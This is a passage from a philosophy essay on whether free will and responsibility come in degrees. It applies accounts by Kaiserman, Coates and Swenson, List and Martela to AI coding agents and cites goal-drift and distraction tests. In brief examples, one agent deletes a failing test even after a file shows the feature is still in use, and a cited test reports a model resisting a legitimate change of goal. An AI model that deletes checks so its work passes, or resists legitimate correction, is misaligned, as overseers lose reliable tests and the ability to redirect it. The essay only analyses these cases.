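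Some results suggest that the correlations among the four measures may be modest. In the logic tests by Islam and colleagues, performance could differ even between two parts of one measure, ignoring irrelevant rules and noticing contradictions. In the study by Song and colleagues, effective empowerment was only loosely related to task performance.

A high correlation could also mislead, because it depends on which systems are in the sample. If we tested 50 thermostats and 50 coding agents, all the measures would correlate strongly with each other, because the thermostats would score near zero on every one. This could happen even if the measures were unrelated among the coding agents, in which case the correlation would not help us rank the agents.

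A general factor also doesn't determine which of two agents ranks higher when each does better on a different measure. If we know only that agent A plans well, a strong correlation between planning and self-monitoring gives us reason to expect that it monitors itself well too. Once we have tested its self-monitoring and found it poor, we no longer need that prediction. A summary score can still conveniently describe a group of agents, but it doesn't establish how much better planning must be to make up for weaker self-monitoring.

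### What is being ranked

Any ranking also has to specify each system's configuration, meaning the model and its tools, memory, instructions and amount of reasoning. Changing any of these can change the scores, as Song and colleagues found with memory and Arike and colleagues found with instructions.

More reasoning can raise one score, as it did for effective empowerment, and lower another, as it did in the noisy tests by Lee and colleagues. The same model at two reasoning settings may therefore be like agents A and B, with neither setting ahead on every measure.

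If model X is harder to distract than model Y in a harness that repeats the goal at every step, but easier to distract in one that states the goal once, then "X resists distraction better than Y" is incomplete unless it specifies the harness. Testing both models in the same harness is simple, but engineers may have designed that harness around one of them, as Anthropic's engineers designed one around Claude Sonnet 4.5.

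Alternatively, testers could give each model the best harness they can find. This comes closer to measuring what the model is capable of, much as we would test a person's self-control when they are rested. But the result would partly depend on how hard the engineers had worked on each harness. If testers want to compare two agents as people use them, they should keep each agent's own tools and memory, because those help determine what it can do. The conclusion then applies to the agents, not to the models inside them.

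A single configuration may also do well in one domain and badly in another. If we scored two agents on the four measures in each of five domains, such as programming, law, shopping, mathematics and customer service, we would have 20 comparisons. If all 20 were unrelated, the chance of dominance would be about one in 524,000. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of comparisons, the chance would be only 2/21, or about 10%. Averaging over the domains would make dominance more common, but we would again have to choose weights.

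### Comparisons between real systems

A working coding agent ranks above an ordinary thermostat on the four measures, though its ranking on range of options depends on the test used. The thermostat represents no future consequences, compares no options and doesn't monitor itself. It scores zero for resistance, so the agent scores at least as high if it responds to relevant reasons at least as often as to irrelevant ones. The thermostat can warm the room and the agent may be unable to, so neither ranks above the other on McCarthy's test of options, which requires the higher-ranked system to be able to achieve everything the other can. The agent ranks higher if we count distinct results or ask which options a system compares. If someone gives the agent control of the heating, it can pass McCarthy's test too.

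McCarthy's own ranking of a car, a chess program and a human, from lowest to highest, also holds up fairly well. The human is ahead of the chess program in life as a whole, since people make plans that last for years and can notice flaws in their own thinking. Within chess, however, a strong program may look further ahead than any human, so the human doesn't outrank it in every domain.

Comparisons on a single measure are better supported than overall ones. In the investment test, GPT-5.1 kept to its assigned goal under conditions in which GPT-4o mini drifted, so GPT-5.1 resisted that kind of pressure better in that harness. This result doesn't show that GPT-5.1 also looks further ahead or considers more options. The growth in METR's task time horizons makes it likely that newer agents have improved in several ways, but it doesn't show that any one agent is ahead on every measure.

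An upgrade can also justify ranking an agent above its earlier version if it makes nothing else worse. If an agent gains the ability to read its own error log and otherwise performs as before, the new version dominates the old one. Engineers would have to check the other measures, because additions can have drawbacks, as tools did in the noisy tests by Lee and colleagues.

The available evidence doesn't support an overall ranking of the leading coding agents from different companies. Their scores are uncertain, they run in different harnesses, and each may be ahead on a different measure. A chess program and a coding agent are also hard to rank. A dog and an LLM agent are even harder, because the agent can compare written plans and respond to an argument, while the dog retains what it learns from its mistakes and pursues goals that no user gave it.

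## Whether free will is a matter of degree or a yes-or-no matter

Free will could come in degrees even without one overall ranking of which agents have more of it. Health comes in degrees, although nobody can say in general whether a person with asthma is healthier than one with a bad knee.

The argument for degrees has two premises:

1. Free will consists in certain capacities for control, such as foreseeing consequences, comparing options and responding to reasons.
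2. Those capacities come in degrees.

These two premises are meant to show that free will also comes in degrees, but that conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. Most compatibilists accept something like the first premise, and the experiments on planning, options, self-monitoring and distraction support the second for AI systems.

### Points inside a circle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes a range property, using the example of being inside a circle. If the circle has a radius of one metre, a point 10 centimetres from the centre and a point 90 centimetres from it are equally inside, even though the second is nearer the edge. Rawls uses the idea to explain how people can differ in their capacity for a sense of justice and still have an equal claim to just treatment, as long as they have a certain minimum of that capacity.

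Free will could be a range property, which everyone who meets a certain standard has equally. Someone who plans a year ahead might then have no more free will than someone who plans a week ahead, because both meet the standard. The argument therefore needs a third premise, that anyone with more of the relevant capacities has more free will. Premises of this form are true of some things, such as wealth, since someone who owns more valuable things is wealthier. They are false of others. Whether water is a liquid depends on its temperature, but water at 60 °C is no more a liquid than water at 20 °C.

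The circle example doesn't refute the graded account either. Points inside a circle lie at different distances from its edge, and we could call some of them "deeply inside" if depth mattered for some purpose. How much free will someone has does seem to matter for blame. Kaiserman (2023), in *Moore on Degrees of Responsibility*, cites R v Campbell, in which a man killed a hitchhiker. Epileptic seizures had damaged the man's frontal lobes, which made it much harder for him to control his emotions and appreciate the significance of his actions. Kaiserman thinks the right response lies somewhere between full blame and a full excuse, depending partly on how severe the impairment was.

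Partial responsibility is hard to explain if every action is either free or unfree. Immanuel Kant regarded each human action as either entirely free or entirely determined by nature, and *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* argues that this leaves him without an adequate account of partial responsibility.

### Degrees above a minimum

John Martin Fischer, one of Dennett's critics, and Mark Ravizza proposed a well-known threshold account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask whether the process that actually produced an action, such as the agent's ordinary deliberation, was "moderately" reasons-responsive. It has to meet two conditions:

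- Receptivity: the agent recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who knows the agent's beliefs and values. Suppose Eric sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but doesn't see a price of $1,001 or $2,000 as one. He fails this condition because he evidently hasn't grasped why the price matters.
- Reactivity: in at least one possible situation, the same process would lead the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

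In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) accept conditions of this kind as a minimum and argue that people who meet them can be more or less responsible. In their example, Marcia promises to collect a friend from the airport, but depression keeps her on the couch. Thomas breaks the same promise because one of his favourite films is on television. Both know they should go. They would also leave home if it caught fire or if a credible caller offered them $1 million to go out, so both meet the condition on reactivity.

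Coates and Swenson measure reactivity by how different the world would have to be for the person to act on a sufficient reason. Thomas would have gone if the film had been a little duller, while it would have taken something like a fire or a large sum of money to get Marcia to go. Thomas is more responsible than Marcia because a smaller change would have been enough for him.

Receptivity also varies. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a convenience store. Either would have walked away after noticing a security camera, so in that respect they are equally reactive. But Alexandra is sensitive to fewer reasons and understands their importance less well, which makes her less responsible. One might object that a bigot who sees no reason to treat people equally would then receive too little blame. Coates and Swenson reply that a person's present receptivity is only part of what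 determines how responsible they are.

Kaiserman identifies a problem with measuring control by how different the world would have to be for the agent to act otherwise. He raises it against the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who sometimes describes control in a similar way. In his example, Alan gives in to temptation and eats a slice of cake, not knowing that Becky has poisoned it. Becky very nearly told him, and if she had, he would not have eaten it. Only a small change in the world was therefore needed for Alan to refrain, but whether Becky warns him has nothing to do with his self-control.

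Coates and Swenson could answer that we should ignore anything causally isolated from the action, a rule they adopt for a related case. Becky's hesitation had no effect on Alan, so it wouldn't count. But the rule makes responsibility depend less on what might have happened and more on what actually caused the action, which is what Kaiserman thinks matters.

### Kaiserman's measure

In *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, Kaiserman (2020) holds that some actions are free and others aren't, but that free will also comes in degrees. On his account, an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive to reasons for or against it when acting. His 2023 paper restates this measure in terms of causes.

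An action usually has several causes that together were enough to bring it about. Kaiserman compares them to people writing a book together, who can each contribute a lot or a little. He measures responsibility by how much the action owed to reasons for it and to the absence of reasons against it. The agent is fully responsible if these were the only causes, partially responsible if other causes also contributed, and not responsible if these contributed nothing.

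The absences matter because two people can act for the same reason with different amounts of control. Suppose Alan and Betty each eat a slice of harmless cake because they want some. Alan wouldn't have eaten it if it had been poisoned and he had known. Betty would have eaten it anyway, because she can't weigh her reasons for eating against any others. The absence of poison was therefore a cause of Alan's action but not of Betty's, so Alan acted more freely.

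The measure can also reduce the credit someone deserves for doing the sensible thing. Suppose a child leaves a marshmallow uneaten to get two later, but would have given in at another time of day or if the marshmallow had been another colour. If, to use invented figures, the child's reasons contributed 60% and these lucky circumstances 40%, the child is 60% responsible for resisting.

Sometimes no such percentages exist. If a safe opens only when two people turn their keys together, it makes little sense to ask who contributed more. The child's reasons and the lucky circumstances may combine in the same way. Kaiserman has tried to define causal contributions using probability, but he still considers it crucial which factors count as causes and which are mere background.

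Kaiserman's measure doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. Suppose a neuroscientist is monitoring Alan's brain and will make him choose the cake if he shows signs of strongly wanting to refuse it. He shows none, and he chooses the cake without her intervening. Alan couldn't have refused, but Kaiserman thinks this doesn't affect his responsibility, because the neuroscientist played no part in his choice. An LLM agent's harness could contain a similar device, which would override any decision to stop work but never has to. By Kaiserman's measure, the agent works as freely as it would without the device.

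Experiments could compare how freely AI systems act. Suppose two coding agents, A and B, each delete a failing test after the user says that the feature it checks no longer exists. Testers then repeat the task but add a file showing that the feature is still in use. This time, A keeps the test and asks the user about it, while B deletes it again. This is evidence that the absence of such a file helped cause A's original deletion but not B's, so A had acted more freely.

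That result covers one action by each agent. To say that one agent is freer overall, testers would have to average over many actions and again decide how much weight to give each kind of action.

Graded theories also disagree about what varies. In *The CMT Model of Free Will*, Vervoort and Blusiewicz (2020) argue that degrees of free will depend on an agent's capacity to make assumptions and use theories, and that agents consciously monitor their free actions. An LLM agent can use many theories, but under this model it has no free will if it isn't conscious.

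### Whether responsibility itself varies

According to Coates and Swenson, Fischer and Ravizza treat moral responsibility purely as a threshold that a person either meets or doesn't, but accept that blameworthiness comes in degrees. On this view, Marcia and Thomas are equally responsible for breaking their promises, but Thomas may deserve more blame simply because he was callous.

A defender of degrees can reply by removing the callousness from the example. Suppose Thomas cares about his friend as much as Marcia does and is only a little tired. He still seems more to blame than she is, because it would have been easier for him to go. The remaining difference between them is in control, which is what Fischer and Ravizza set a threshold for. Fischer and Ravizza can still use "responsible" to mean only that someone meets that threshold, but then much of the disagreement is about how to use the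 word.

Philosophers also disagree about abilities. Fischer and Ravizza require so little reactivity because they think a process that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any other. On their view, if Marcia would leave home for $1 million, she is able to leave to keep a promise. Others think they require too little. Michael McKenna, for instance, suggests that the agent should react in more than one possible situation.

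This claim is hard to test on people because nobody can replay Marcia's day, but testers can run an AI agent from the same starting point hundreds of times. In the logic tests by Islam and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B never reacted to a contradiction, though the instructions may partly explain this. But if a clear reason of one kind made no difference in any of 500 runs, the model's reactions to other reasons would be poor evidence that it could react to this one.

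### Strawson's argument

Galen Strawson, whom Farnsworth tried to answer, doesn't think that capacities such as foresight are enough for true responsibility. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People act as they do because of what they are like, including their desires, beliefs and character.
2. To be truly responsible for an action, they would have to be truly responsible for being like that, at least in the respects that led to the action.
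3. They would therefore have to have chosen to be like that, for reasons they already had.
4. They would also have to be truly responsible for having those reasons, which would require an earlier choice, and so on without end.

Nobody can complete such a series, so nobody is truly responsible for anything. This holds whether or not determinism is true, because a random start to the series wouldn't be the person's own choice either.

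Strawson's argument also rules out degrees of the freedom he has in mind. Someone may spend years making herself more patient, but she does so with motives and abilities that trace back to ones she didn't choose. Making more choices doesn't bring her any closer to having created herself. By this argument, humans, thermostats and coding agents all lack that freedom entirely.

List replies that when we ask whether someone acted freely, we don't normally require control over everything that formed them. A judge wants to know whether the defendant was sleepwalking or acting under a compulsion, not whether they created their own character. Kaiserman similarly holds that reasons can make an action free however they came about. These replies show that people who lack the freedom Strawson describes can still differ in their control over what they do, but not that anyone has that freedom. Strawson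 could agree that people differ in this way while denying that either Marcia or Thomas ultimately deserves blame.

Suppose a hypnotist gives a man a passion for stamps overnight, and the next morning the man buys a rare one. On Kaiserman's account, which ignores where reasons came from, he may act as freely as a lifelong collector. The same would be true of a language model that a developer retrained yesterday to value something new. If that seems wrong, we can add a requirement about history without requiring that agents create themselves. Dennett's distinction between causing and controlling suggests requiring that nobody else is still controlling the agent.

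### List's checklist and Martela's verdict

List writes that judgments of free will "may thus come in degrees", although his checklist seems to set a threshold. He also places the capacity to take initiative on a continuum, depending on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. A drone that monitors a coastline over a long period and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance takes more initiative than a self-driving car, which does nothing until someone gives it a destination.

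These claims are consistent if we assume that the three conditions determine whether a system has any free will and that systems that meet them can have more or less of it. List says such systems can differ in how rich their agency is, how wide their choices are and how much control they have over their actions.

List denies free will to the chess computer because a fixed rule is enough to explain its moves. Doubling its search depth would make it play better, but a fixed rule would still be enough to explain its moves. So a better chess program has no more free will than a worse one, since neither has any. McCarthy required less for free will and attributed a minimal kind to chess programs because they compare consequences.

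List's requirement leaves room for borderline cases. He credits a system with free will only if describing it as making choices is clearly the better explanation, and one explanation can be better than another by a little or a lot. He could reply that only the evidence varies in this way, since he treats a good explanation as a sign of agency, not as what makes something an agent. Similarly, someone may be only 60% sure that a distant figure is a person, even though being a person is not a matter of degree.

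However, the conditions can also be met to different degrees. A system's intentions might make the difference to what it does in nearly all situations or in only two-thirds of them, and List requires "sufficient" control without giving a figure.

Martela applies the same conditions and reaches a firmer verdict, that Voyager has functional free will. Voyager, his main real example, is an agent from 2023 that uses GPT-4 to play the building game Minecraft. It proposes its own next task, such as making an iron pickaxe, and writes code to carry it out. It revises the code if the game returns an error, and saves working code for later use. Martela argues that nobody can explain this behaviour without crediting Voyager with goals, alternatives and intentions that guide what it does.

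He distinguishes this from physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. The two differ in kind, not in degree. List objects that the term "functional free will" may sound like a lesser form. He prefers to say just "free will", which he thinks exists only at the level of agents.

Saying only that Voyager has free will leaves out how limited its choices are. It picks its own tasks, but only inside a game and in pursuit of a general aim that its designers wrote, to discover as many different things as it can. A coding agent with access to a company's network might also count as having free will. To describe how the two differ, Martela would need something like the degrees of free will that List allows.

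### Agency without a dividing line

Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether AI systems are agents. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue against what they call the threshold model of agency, which uses a sharp criterion, or set of criteria, to separate agents from everything else. They think agency has several dimensions and comes in degrees, and that looking for a dividing line gets in the way of ethical questions about AI.

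One of their examples is CarynAI, a chatbot that an influencer trained on recordings of herself and marketed as a "virtual girlfriend" for $1 a minute. By May 2023 it had about 1,000 customers. To judge what such a product may do to relationships, we need to know how it responds to social norms and how it affects its users. We can study both without deciding whether it is an agent in the sense that an adult human is.

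Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, agree that the usual thresholds are too closely modelled on humans, but they want to replace them with a better one. They see a categorical difference between having agency and having some agent-like qualities, because we trust agents but only rely on machines. They argue that we could trust a language model to work on its own if it were an agent like us, but should keep fail-safes in place if it only has agent-like qualities.

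In van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model, an agent's surroundings, the ways it can act on them, and its accessible history always influence its actions and goals, which change all three in turn. Accessible history means what the agent has learned and achieved as an individual. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but that adding memory and tools might produce one.

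The argument from trust is weak. People trust one another to different extents and with different things. A hospital may let a junior doctor prescribe painkillers but not operate alone, though nobody doubts that she is an agent. People also use fail-safes with one another, as when two pilots check each other's work.

The parts of their model also come in degrees. An LLM agent that begins each session with a one-page summary of its past work has some accessible history, and one that can search all its old logs has more. It is unclear how much would be enough. But Symons and Abumusab also need a limit, since a scale of agency that included every object would give a rock some degree of agency. They can exclude rocks by requiring some minimal ability to adapt, while still allowing agency to vary in degree above that minimum.

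### Whether AI capacities come apart

One might accept yes-or-no verdicts for people and still think AI systems need a graded description. In healthy adults, the capacities for control usually occur together. Someone who can hold down a job can probably also remember a promise, compare two flats and notice a mistake in a shopping list. List says people normally acquire such competences as they become competent adults. A single verdict, such as "she was acting freely", can therefore convey a lot of information.

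Suppose free will requires four capacities, each of which either meets a standard or doesn't, so there are 16 possible combinations. If the capacities always occur together, only two combinations exist, and we can tell from a yes-or-no answer which one a person has. If all 16 exist, a yes still means that all four capacities meet the standard, but a no leaves 15 possibilities.

AI systems can combine strengths and weaknesses in unusual ways. In the tests by Menon and colleagues, the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted pressure to drop its goal but also resisted a legitimate change of goal. In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed some very long tasks but occasionally failed very short ones. These results show that strong performance in one respect doesn't reliably indicate strong performance in another, even when the two seem closely related, but they come from separate tests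 and don't show how common such gaps are across AI systems in general.

The contrast with humans is easy to exaggerate, because people can also recognise reasons without being able to act on them. Marcia recognises her reasons but struggles to act on them, and teenagers often know that something is risky before they can resist it. Kaiserman describes people with addictions who take a drug while recognising that they have no reason to. Most people have also met an excellent planner who can't ignore a phone. A single verdict works for adults partly because we already know a lot about what ordinary adults are like, so it only has to rule out serious impairment. We have no similar standard for an ordinary coding agent.

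If the capacities involved in free will vary more independently in AI systems than in humans, that is a reason to describe each capacity separately rather than give each system a single degree of free will. An overall score of 6 out of 10 would conceal the differences almost as much as a yes or no. A single scale would work better for humans, if their capacities rise and fall together.

### Decisions that need a cut-off

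Some decisions have only two outcomes. A court convicts or acquits, and a company either lets an agent release software without review or doesn't. A threshold theorist may say that such decisions need a line between the free and the unfree, or at least between enough control and too little.

A decision can need a cut-off even if nothing changes abruptly at that point. Suppose a company saves $100 in reviewers' time when an agent releases sound code on its own, and loses $900 when the code is faulty. If p is the chance that the code is sound, the company gains on average when 100p is greater than 900(1 − p), which is when p is above 90%. If a fault would cost $9,900, the cut-off rises to 99%. The same agent, with a 95% success rate, would qualify in the first case but not in the second, because the cut-off depends on the company's costs.

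Blame is a harder case, because it seems unfair to punish one person severely and excuse another who had almost the same amount of control. Kaiserman recounts that English and Scottish law dealt with this differently. In the seventeenth century, the English jurist Matthew Hale accepted that insanity could be partial but thought partial insanity excused no offence. His Scottish contemporary George Mackenzie thought it should reduce the punishment in proportion.

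Scottish courts came to let juries convict such defendants but recommend mercy. In an 1867 case, a judge went further and invited the jury to convict a man of culpable homicide instead of murder because of his state of mind. England introduced a similar defence of diminished responsibility in 1957, though only for murder. Courts made an arbitrary line less unfair by adding an intermediate verdict, without first discovering where responsibility begins. Membership of Dennett's moral agents club could likewise be a social status with a boundary that people set.

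Companies can also split many decisions about AI agents into smaller ones. An agent might have permission to read files but not change them, or to propose changes that a person must approve. Each permission still needs its own cut-off, but a misplaced cut-off matters less when the steps between permissions are small.

The graded account is compatible with some real boundaries. Kaiserman's measure separates an action to which reasons contributed nothing from one to which they contributed a little. On List's view, a chess computer differs from a system that really makes choices. These boundaries separate having no free will from having some, and an agent that has only just crossed one may still be far too unreliable to release software without review.
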